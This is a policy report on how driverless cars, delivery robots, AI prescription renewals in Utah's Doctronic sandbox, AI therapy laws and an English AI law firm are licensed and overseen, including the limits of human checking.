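Much of this disagreement goes away if the law separates two decisions. The state can assess once, for all its cities, whether the software can drive, which is a technical question. Local officials are likely to know first whether a particular street outside a school is a good place for that software at eight in the morning. Austin's school district wanted Waymo's cars kept away during certain hours. This was a far smaller demand than a veto or an inspection of Waymo's code, but Texas law gave the district no way to require it. Congress may narrow local power further. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), a House panel advanced a bill in February 2026 that would limit state and local rules.

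### Minneapolis and the human monitor

Minnesota did not pass HF 3513 or any other bill on driverless cars. That left Waymo's legal position uncertain, because the state's traffic rules are generally written for a driver who can take responsibility after a crash or a traffic stop. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) also reports that it was unclear whether cities had the legal authority to act in the state's place.

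Minneapolis tried to require driverless taxi companies to get a city license and put a "human monitor" behind the wheel of each car, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Under the proposed ordinance, each monitor would have had to hold a driver's license and be paid at least the minimum wage. The rules would have started in October 2027. Council member Robin Wonsley, a sponsor, said that left time to adjust them while the city worked on a fuller framework.

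The council approved the ordinance on October 1, 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). An attempt to override the veto on October 15 failed 7 to 5 (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*); it needed nine votes. Supporters promised to try again, and St. Paul's council told its planning commission to study the subject (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). Waymo was still testing in Minneapolis at the time, with people at the wheel and no customers.

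Waymo called the proposal to require a person in the driver's seat "a de facto ban". That seems right economically, because a robotaxi saves money mainly by not paying a driver. The sponsors said openly that they wanted to protect the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. That is a legitimate aim for a council, but it is different from making driving safe, and a condition designed for one aim may serve the other badly.

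The monitor has some value as a safety measure. California also requires one in its first stage of testing, but a company there can move past that stage after enough miles and a successful application. Minneapolis would have required the monitor in commercial service. The monitor also has to pay attention to be effective, which is difficult in a car that nearly always drives well. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone.

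Frey's office called the ordinance "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to take authority over driverless cars away from the city. Austin's experience with fingerprint checks suggests that the warning was sound. If a company complains to the state legislature about a strict local rule, the legislature may remove milder local powers along with it. The veto also blocked the company license, which was probably the more useful part of the ordinance. The license would have given Minneapolis a named operator to deal with and a permission it could suspend, without deciding in advance that every car needed a person in it.

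### New York City's testing permits

New York City has its own permit for automated vehicles, but it covers only testing. A company needs approval from both the state and the city's Department of Transportation. Under rules the city announced in 2024, an applicant must keep a trained operator in the car and submit information from its earlier tests, including crashes and how often operators had to take control.

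The department issued its first permit to Waymo in August 2025. It allowed up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, each with a specialist behind the wheel. The permit was due to expire in late September, but the city extended it. It did not let Waymo carry paying passengers, which also requires licenses from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission.

The short term and small fleet gave the city a lot of control at little risk, but they also limited what it could learn. Eight supervised cars can show whether the company answers the department's questions and whether its cars can handle double-parked trucks, but they are unlikely to show how several hundred cars with nobody inside would behave in a power cut.

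New York City could be this selective because state law already required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial driverless service outside the city, but she withdrew the plan in February. If the legislature legalizes driverless taxis statewide, the wording of that law will determine whether the city can still require its own permit.

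### The bill that failed in Washington

Washington, D.C., is not part of a state, so its council can write the kind of permit that the DMV writes in California, although Congress can overturn the District's laws. For now, the District allows companies only to test, and only with an operator in the car, according to a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would have created a commercial permit under the District's transportation department. BillTrack50, a service that summarizes legislation, lists among the permit's conditions a plan for dealing with first responders, a plan for keeping the service running, and substantial liability insurance. The maker of the driving system would count as the operator for traffic tickets and civil claims. If the vehicle's logs showed that the system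 had been active within 30 seconds of an incident, the law would presume that it was driving. This presumption is sensible because a system that switched itself off just before a crash could otherwise leave somebody else with the blame.

Most of the argument at the July hearing was about money and the number of vehicles. A company would have paid $1 million to apply and $5 million for a three-year permit, while a human-driven ride-hailing service pays $5,500 in application fees, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*. The proposal also included a tax of 15 cents a mile, an initial cap of 200 vehicles, and a ban on paid rides until 2028.

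Each of these terms made the others harsher. The $6 million, spread over 200 cars and three years, comes to $10,000 per car per year. A car that drove 50,000 miles a year would owe another $7,500 in mileage tax. A company that got its permit at the start of 2027 would have been unable to charge anyone for a third of the term. The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* supported the bill but called for a cap of at least 600 vehicles, clear performance thresholds for exceeding it, and the same mileage tax on human-driven rides. The thresholds seem the best of these ideas because, unlike a flat fee, they give the company a reason to perform well.

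*Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that the council's transportation committee voted the bill down on November 12, 2026. The vote keeps robotaxis out of Washington, because District law prohibits them until the council acts. In San Diego, robotaxis keep running even if the city's request fails, because the state has already approved them. Opponents in Washington therefore needed only to defeat a bill, while those in San Diego have to persuade a legislature.

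### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

Cities have had more freedom to regulate delivery robots, the wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries along the sidewalk. Cities manage sidewalks closely, and no established body of state law covered these robots when they arrived.

San Francisco wrote one of the strictest permits for sidewalk robots. Its 2017 ordinance allowed only testing and capped the number of robots at three per company and nine citywide. Robots could go no faster than three miles an hour, and a human operator had to stay within 30 feet. The city confined the tests to wide sidewalks in mainly industrial districts and required liability insurance. Postmates, a delivery company, received the first permit in 2019.

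San Francisco's permit kept the sidewalks clear largely by keeping delivery robots away from customers. It required a person to walk beside each robot, so the robots saved no labor, and it limited them to industrial districts, where few people order food. The companies expanded elsewhere, often on university campuses. The city therefore learned little about how a real service would affect wheelchair users or crowded corners, the concerns behind the ordinance.

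Chicago tried a looser approach, a pilot program that lets companies make deliveries until 2027, when the council must decide whether to continue. The robots travel at up to about five miles an hour while staff watch remotely. Coco and Serve Robotics brought robots to several neighborhoods, and a resident's petition to pause the program collected thousands of signatures in late 2025. The opposition is inconvenient for the council but useful, because it can consider complaints based on residents' experience with the robots. Because the permission expires automatically, the companies have to make the case for keeping it.

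States have begun to take over here too. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows delivery robots that weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo, about as much as a large motorcycle. They can travel at 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas, four times San Francisco's speed limit. It is hard to see how one statewide limit could suit both a wide suburban path and a narrow city sidewalk.

### Britain's consent rule

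In Britain, as with the hospital shuttle, a national agency issues the permit. But under the Automated Vehicles Act, a service that resembles a taxi or private hire car also needs the consent of each local licensing authority whose area it would serve. These are the same councils that license human taxi drivers. Transport for London is the authority for the whole capital.

The rule gives a British council a veto that national law recognizes, which San Diego, Austin and Minneapolis all lack. The six-week limit and the duty to give written reasons also apply, as in the shuttle example. They should discourage councils from refusing by delay and leave a record of why a council said no. A council that refused only to protect its taxi trade would have to say so in writing or give another reason.

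However, a council that is happy with the service except outside one school cannot write that exception into the permit itself. Because the council can refuse consent, the company has a strong reason to change its application beforehand, but the council depends on the national agency to make any agreed change an enforceable condition. A company also needs only one consent to operate across London, while one that wants to serve a cluster of smaller towns may need consent from several councils, any of which can refuse and leave a gap in the service area.

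Applications opened in May 2026, and less than seven months is too little time to show whether councils will refuse often or on what grounds. London will be the most informative place to watch. Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers there, and Uber and the British company Wayve had announced their own pilot. Transport for London also licenses the city's black cabs, so if it ever refuses, its written reasons will show how well the rule separates concern about the streets from concern about the taxi trade.

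## Can a state authorize an AI system to prescribe medicine under conditions?

California and Britain wrote new permits for driverless cars. Utah had no permit for an AI system that prescribes medicine, and state and federal rules let only licensed professionals prescribe. In January 2026, Utah announced that it would not enforce its own licensing rules against one company, Doctronic, as long as the company's AI renewed prescriptions on the terms of a written agreement.

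The licensing rule exists because patients usually can't tell whether a drug is still safe for them. A license assures the patient and the pharmacist that whoever signed the prescription has trained and passed examinations, and it gives the state someone to discipline for a careless decision. Renewals are more routine than first prescriptions, but they still call for judgment. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds after six months that a patient's health has changed, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

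### A promise not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a state suspends certain rules for one company for a limited time and on agreed terms. Companies negotiate their safeguards with the Office, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one at the start of 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

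The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite the word "draft" in its title. The Office, Doctronic and the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing laws, signed it in October 2025, more than two months before the announcement.

Under the agreement, the Division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and it relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal decided by the AI.

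These promises hold only while Doctronic keeps to the terms, which makes the terms enforceable. They bind only the Division, so patients can still sue and federal law still applies in full. In effect the agreement is a specific permit, but the company has much less protection than Waymo has in California. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, without a hearing, and Doctronic can leave just as freely.

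The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The list ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but excludes injectable drugs. The AI may not issue a first prescription, change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, though the agreement doesn't specify how many.

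The agreement does not require insurance either. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a law firm's briefing, refers to "contractual malpractice coverage" for the AI's decisions, but the agreement only obliges Doctronic to have adequate financial resources and to protect the state from claims. Doctronic may well have bought a policy anyway. However, its terms of service said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), four months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked for the malpractice clause to be removed and for the cap not to apply to renewals, but it should have read the terms before launch.

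### One renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient in rural Utah has run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and opens a free account on Doctronic's website. Before the patient goes further, Doctronic must disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use the conversation, and how to complain to the Office.

An outside service then verifies the patient's identity. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. Next it queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

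If the records agree, the AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor checks each recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

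The doctor who originally prescribed the lisinopril gets no alert about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their own doctors, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts record. Leaving out the alert seems like a mistake, because an automatic message would cost almost nothing and the original doctor is the person most likely to know of a reason the patient should have stopped taking the drug.

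When a reporter in Salt Lake City tried the service with a normally eligible prescription, it refused the request and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The reporter had refilled the prescription recently, so the refusal may have been correct.

### When the doctors step back

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

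| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | Everyone later | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Sheppard Mullin and Axios (citing Politico) both give the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement's text sets it at 250 patients in total. The drug list has nine classes, so the per-class threshold would require doctors to check 2,250 renewals before full automation. The per-class threshold is also better, because if most of the first 250 patients take blood pressure drugs, doctors will have seen very few of the AI's decisions about blood thinners.

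The agreement lists measures for assessing the AI, such as how often it approves a request and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no threshold for any of them. State officials later wrote that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before moving to Phase Two. They didn't define the term, so the Office must judge whether Doctronic has met the requirement.

Even a first phase with no dangerous errors would provide little evidence about how often rare ones occur. If doctors check 250 patients' renewals and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of dangerous errors is below about 3 in 250, or 1.2%. A further 1,000 clean cases would lower that limit to about 0.24%. At an error rate of 0.24%, a system renewing 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 240 dangerous errors annually.

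Every month, Doctronic sends the Office a random sample of cases and reports on requests accepted and denied, doctors' agreement with the AI, and complaints. It must also report any harm it becomes aware of. But a patient who goes to the emergency room with internal bleeding may never tell the company, and the agreement doesn't require the hospital to tell it either. The absence of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same problem arises with robotaxi incidents that only the operator can see.

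### Results so far

Utah published results for the first five months as percentages, without giving the number of requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

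Unnecessary referrals take up some of a patient's time. It matters more when the system recommends a renewal that a doctor would not have approved yet, which happens in six or seven of every 100 requests. In Phase Three, most of these renewals would go through without a doctor's review.

The state also offered a more flattering figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and that 97% of recommended renewals were approved by at least one of the two. As described, the second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes the fairer claim that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. A second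 doctor would need to review a random sample of all the cases to establish that.

There are two other reasons to be careful with the 91% figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new ulcer, the reviewer might see nothing wrong. The state has since started an independent review.

Still, this is better evidence than Utah had at the start. Doctronic's application relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which did not test renewals. In that study, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. State officials nevertheless cited agreement of more than 99% when defending the pilot, as Axios reported in *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The figure from real renewals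 was eight points lower.

About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under hostile use, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

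The Office also admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, though the possible benefit is substantial. Its May memorandum cites estimates of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and reports that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But an expired prescription is only one reason people stop taking a drug, and a faster renewal doesn't help a patient who can't afford the drug.

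In August, seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One. Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced a later phase by December 2026. If the threshold is 250 patients, either few people have used the service or the Office is holding it back, but without a case count it is impossible to tell which. The original 12-month term ran out in late October. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but no public notice of one has appeared.

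### The medical board's objection

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and whether the drug still works. The members also objected that the state had started the pilot without consulting them.

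The state refused the next day. The directors of the Office and the Division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in Phase One. They reminded the members that the board is advisory and added in a footnote that such letters should result from public meetings, but they invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

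The state defended the pilot by citing doctors' assessments in Phase One. Its answer was accurate for that phase, but the board was worried about renewals without a doctor's assessment, which the agreement is designed to allow in later phases.

Only the Office and Doctronic could end the agreement at will. The Division had also signed it, but the termination clause does not mention the Division. The board could advise both agencies but not compel them. Like San Diego's transit agency, it had relevant knowledge but no veto. The Office and the Division both belong to the Department of Commerce, which had announced the pilot as a "groundbreaking partnership". The officials denied having a stake in the outcome of the test, and there is no evidence of a financial one. Still, a department that has publicly celebrated a project will find it awkward to stop it three months later.

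The letter had some effect. On May 6 the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized its inclusion on the list. The slides for the board confirm that one drug was removed, which is consistent with Fierce Healthcare's later count of 191. Perrone mentions several removed drugs, perhaps including some that clinicians removed before launch.

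Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors medical AI, told Perrone that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an income to protect, but the critics had a sound medical point about at least one drug, flecainide. The experts the Office chose had left it on the list, and the Office changed its mind after the boards' members objected.

The Office also proposed tighter conditions for riskier drugs. Patients on three named blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. That proposal leaves out ticagrelor, a similar drug on the same list. Patients on steroids such as prednisone would need regular visits, and those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

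The Office was more lenient on the larger question of medical records. Critics wanted the AI to see a patient's full record, since pharmacy data show which drugs a patient received but not how well their kidneys work. The Office considered requiring such records or a free telehealth visit, but decided that Doctronic should instead recommend them and note why a patient declined. It argued, fairly, that pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency 30-day refill without a full record, and that a requirement would shut out some people who have no regular doctor. It also argued that its drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. That claim is doubtful, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memorandum gives as an example of one for which kidney tests are relevant.

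Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected, writing to the Office in May that automated renewals cannot safely be treated as low risk. In June the American College of Physicians, or ACP, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. By August the Office had set up a joint working group with the board, and it has asked members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The doctors can therefore give their views before launch, which they could not do with Doctronic, but they still have no vote.

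### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since made other agreements. One with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, again excluding controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). August AI also has a pilot, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

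State officials had reassured the board in April that Doctronic's AI was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions. That was true, but the prohibition was only a term in Doctronic's contract. Less than six months later, the state allowed another company's AI to start new prescriptions, with no sign that Doctronic had completed even the first phase of its pilot. Acne is a mild condition, and a pilot with close review is a reasonable way to study AI prescribing for it. But the five-month results the state had published from Doctronic's pilot covered only Phase One, in which a doctor checks each renewal before it goes out, so they could not show how an AI prescriber performs without that check.

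Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny. She wrote *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, and is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.

### Is the AI a doctor or a device?

Utah could waive only state law. States have long licensed the people who practice medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated the devices they use. Software that interviews a patient and decides on a prescription fits both descriptions.

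Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which would leave the matter to the state. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, considers it a device. In KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), he objects that the state has waived its checks while the federal government has signaled that it will not apply its own. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also reads the FDA's guidance as covering this use.

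The device argument seems the stronger one, and it gets stronger with each phase. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. In Phase One, Doctronic can at least argue that it qualifies, because a doctor reviews every renewal. By Phase Three that argument is weaker, because there is usually no professional for the software to advise.

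The FDA has not tested this argument. A spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A bill in Congress, still in committee in April, would let AI systems prescribe with state approval, and Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is at least unsettled.

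The FDA's inaction lets the pilot continue but gives Doctronic no lasting right to operate it. The Utah agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. If future FDA leaders decided that the AI was an unapproved device, Doctronic could not use the state's promise as a defense.

### Licensing an AI system

Bressman proposes instead to license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. A system would have to meet a common standard before clinical use, and regulators would keep supervising it afterward. FDA review suits software with one narrow task, such as reading a scan. But a general model can interpret tests, adjust doses and counsel patients, which in Bressman's view makes it more like a practitioner.

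Bressman compares medical AI to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how widely medical schools varied in quality. States still license doctors, but they rely on national bodies to accredit schools and set examinations, and Bressman wants an equivalent for AI. An examination alone would not be enough, because a model can pass one and still invent facts, agree too readily with patients or behave unpredictably in practice.

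A common standard would fix a weakness in Utah's approach. Doctronic proposed the safety protocol in its agreement, and the state reviewed it and attached it to the contract. The next company can negotiate a different protocol. With a published standard, both would face the same test, and outsiders could see whether either had passed.

The analogy with a doctor fails in a few places. A doctor is essentially the same person a year after qualifying, but Doctronic can change its software whenever it likes. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. A license would have to cover a particular version and specify which changes require a new test. This is already a problem with California's driverless car permits.

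Because one licensed AI could treat patients across a whole state, the state should require much more evidence for it than for a new doctor. Software has no career to lose along with its license, as a doctor might, so the penalties have to fall on the company behind it. Boards can still discipline the physicians who work with the AI, except where a sandbox agreement has waived that power.

Licensing an AI system does not guarantee that it meets a demanding standard. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a Cicero Institute template. Without a national body to set the standard, a company could start in whichever state had the weakest requirements.

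Utah lists physician-style licensing among its long-term options. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would handle enforcement afterward. This division of work is sensible, but the FDA is currently reluctant to do the evaluation. Phase One already resembles a residency because a doctor makes the final decision on what the AI proposes. Utah could improve it without waiting for the FDA by publishing the agreement rate that Doctronic must reach before Phase Two and having doctors who are not paid by the company measure that rate.

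## How do the licenses of doctors, therapists and lawyers limit their use of AI?

Outside sandbox agreements like Utah's, doctors remain accountable for how they use AI. If they rely on it carelessly, a state medical board can reprimand them, fine them or revoke their licenses. The company that built the software usually has no license for the board to revoke.

Suppose an AI system drafts a treatment plan that includes a drug the patient is allergic to, and the doctor signs it. The medical board can discipline the doctor for not handling the draft as a competent doctor would have. But it cannot order the developer to fix the software, and other doctors may keep using the same version. California's DMV has more power over Waymo, because Waymo both holds the permit and runs the software.

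### What medical boards expect of doctors

The main American guidance is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose 69 members license and discipline doctors. The policy starts from the principle that boards regulate physicians and not their tools, and it holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Under the policy, boards should apply more scrutiny to a doctor's conduct as the tool's work comes closer to practicing medicine.

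Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why. Patients should know when AI is used in their care and should consent first, and doctors must check any records that AI writes for them. Failure to check records may well lead to the first disciplinary cases, since inadequate records accounted for 6% of board discipline between 2015 and 2019.

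The policy is harder to apply when nobody can trace how an AI system reached its answer. Doctors may still use such systems, but they are expected to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its answer and to explain why following it met the standard of care. They can use the patient's chart to explain why they followed the answer, but their account of how the AI reached it may be only a plausible guess.

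The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) cannot discipline anyone, so each board decides what to adopt. The New Mexico Medical Board adopted much of the federation's language. Its *AI Policy* (2025) lists possible penalties from a letter of concern to license revocation, and the board judges each use of AI individually.

FSMB has not yet revised the 2024 policy, but it has promised recommendations or model guidelines from a new workgroup, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The 2024 policy depends on the doctor's reasons, so it offers little guidance when no doctor was involved. The workgroup's report is due in April 2027, according to Sherman's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), slides in which a federation lawyer gave personal views. Sherman also notes that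 Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a license, which would rule out the kind of AI license Bressman proposes.

No American medical board appears to have publicly disciplined a doctor for misusing AI, although 81% of physicians reported using AI in a national survey cited in Sherman's slides. The slides also describe a review of the minutes of 63 boards, 24 of which had put AI on the agenda since 2023. Most were still learning about the subject, and the slides mention no disciplinary case. Some cases may be filed under ordinary headings such as poor records or misdiagnosis. Sherman asks boards whether their complaint process would recognize a complaint about AI, which suggests that some would not.

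### Illinois redraws the therapist's job

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) leaves doctors to judge which tasks to give to AI. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, instead changes therapists' scope of practice by listing the tasks they may not give to AI.

| Task | May a licensed therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | Yes |
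| Preparing therapy notes | Yes, but a client whose session is recorded or transcribed must first consent in writing |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Only if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| Communicating with a client as part of therapy | No |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | No |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | No |

The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the AI produces in the permitted uses. Consent must be specific, so a client's acceptance of a clinic's general terms of use does not count.

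The ban on using AI to detect emotions seems too broad. A therapist may approve a treatment plan that an AI wrote, but apparently may not use software that flags signs of despair in a session transcript, even if the therapist reads every flagged passage. The Act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a "licensed professional". Read literally, it doesn't apply its limits on AI to psychiatrists, but it also doesn't allow them to offer therapy, which the legislature almost certainly didn't intend.

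The Act also applies to companies, including developers without a professional license. Nobody may offer or advertise therapy in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it, although the Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which also licenses therapists, can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. A social workers' association quoted by IDFPR (2025) credited the department with a "pivotal role" in advising on the law.

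By early December 2026 there was no public report of a fine or order under the Act. Its clearest effect so far was that Ash Therapy, an AI therapy service, chose to block users in Illinois until it knew what the law required, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. The same report describes enforcement as driven by complaints, which suits a service that advertises openly but works badly inside a therapist's office, where a client has no easy way to discover that the therapist approved an AI's treatment plan without reading it. The Act requires disclosure only when a session is recorded or transcribed.

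Other states have followed Illinois anyway. In June 2026, Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word and Vermont passed its own version, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker. By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counted seven states with bans. The laws differ. Tennessee's, for instance, only forbids presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional.

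### An AI law firm in England

In England and Wales, a company that runs an AI can itself be licensed as a law firm. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized one such company, Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA spent eight months examining the product, the people and the risks, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

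A plumber whose customer hasn't paid, for example, would upload the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is still within the legal time limit and, if the customer is a company, whether it looks solvent. It then offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the customer disputes the debt, the plumber explains the customer's reasons and Garfield drafts a reply. Garfield can then issue the claim, respond to a defense and prepare the documents for trial.

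The plumber must approve each step. The SRA also required safeguards for confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and confirmed that the firm had a process for checking the quality of its work. The system may not propose case law, because language models too often invent cases. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

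The client's approval and the lawyer's check guard against different mistakes. A client who is a plumber knows whether the job was finished in March but probably not whether a court document states the law correctly, and depends on the firm to check that. The firm's co-founder Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, at first monitored every document from live claims. He planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, once he was confident of the results.

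Garfield won its first trial in 2026. A freelance consultant recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees after a three-hour hearing, and the judge dismissed the other side's counterclaim. Garfield had prepared the case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it. By then clients had started more than 600 claims, and the firm had recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The consultant could not have afforded lawyers for the whole case, so Garfield offers a real benefit to clients like this one. But one victory in a dispute over an oral agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. How often the firm's lawyers find a serious mistake would be more useful to know, but neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have published that.

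Accounts also differ on how much human checking remains. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) reports that Garfield prepared every trial document without a human lawyer's involvement. Two months earlier, Young had told Thomas (2026) in *Future of law* that a lawyer checks documents made with a language model before they go out. Both accounts could be true if "prepared" means only "drafted", but the difference matters to a client relying on that check.

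The SRA has since authorized LawFairy, an immigration service built mainly on fixed legal rules. But a company can often offer AI legal help in England without joining this system. The government recently named four companies that use AI to widen access to justice, and three of them were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*).

### Does the professional really check?

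All of these arrangements rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, which gets harder as the AI improves. If one letter in 200 contains a serious error, a solicitor who checks 40 letters a day will see about one a week. Finding no serious errors in the other 199, the solicitor learns to see checking as a waste of time. AI also increases the amount of work to be checked. A partner at the Canadian firm McCarthy Tétrault described a document review that took one hour instead of six, but the senior lawyers who must approve such work have no more time than before.

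Experiments suggest that wrong AI advice can easily mislead even experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the supposed AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

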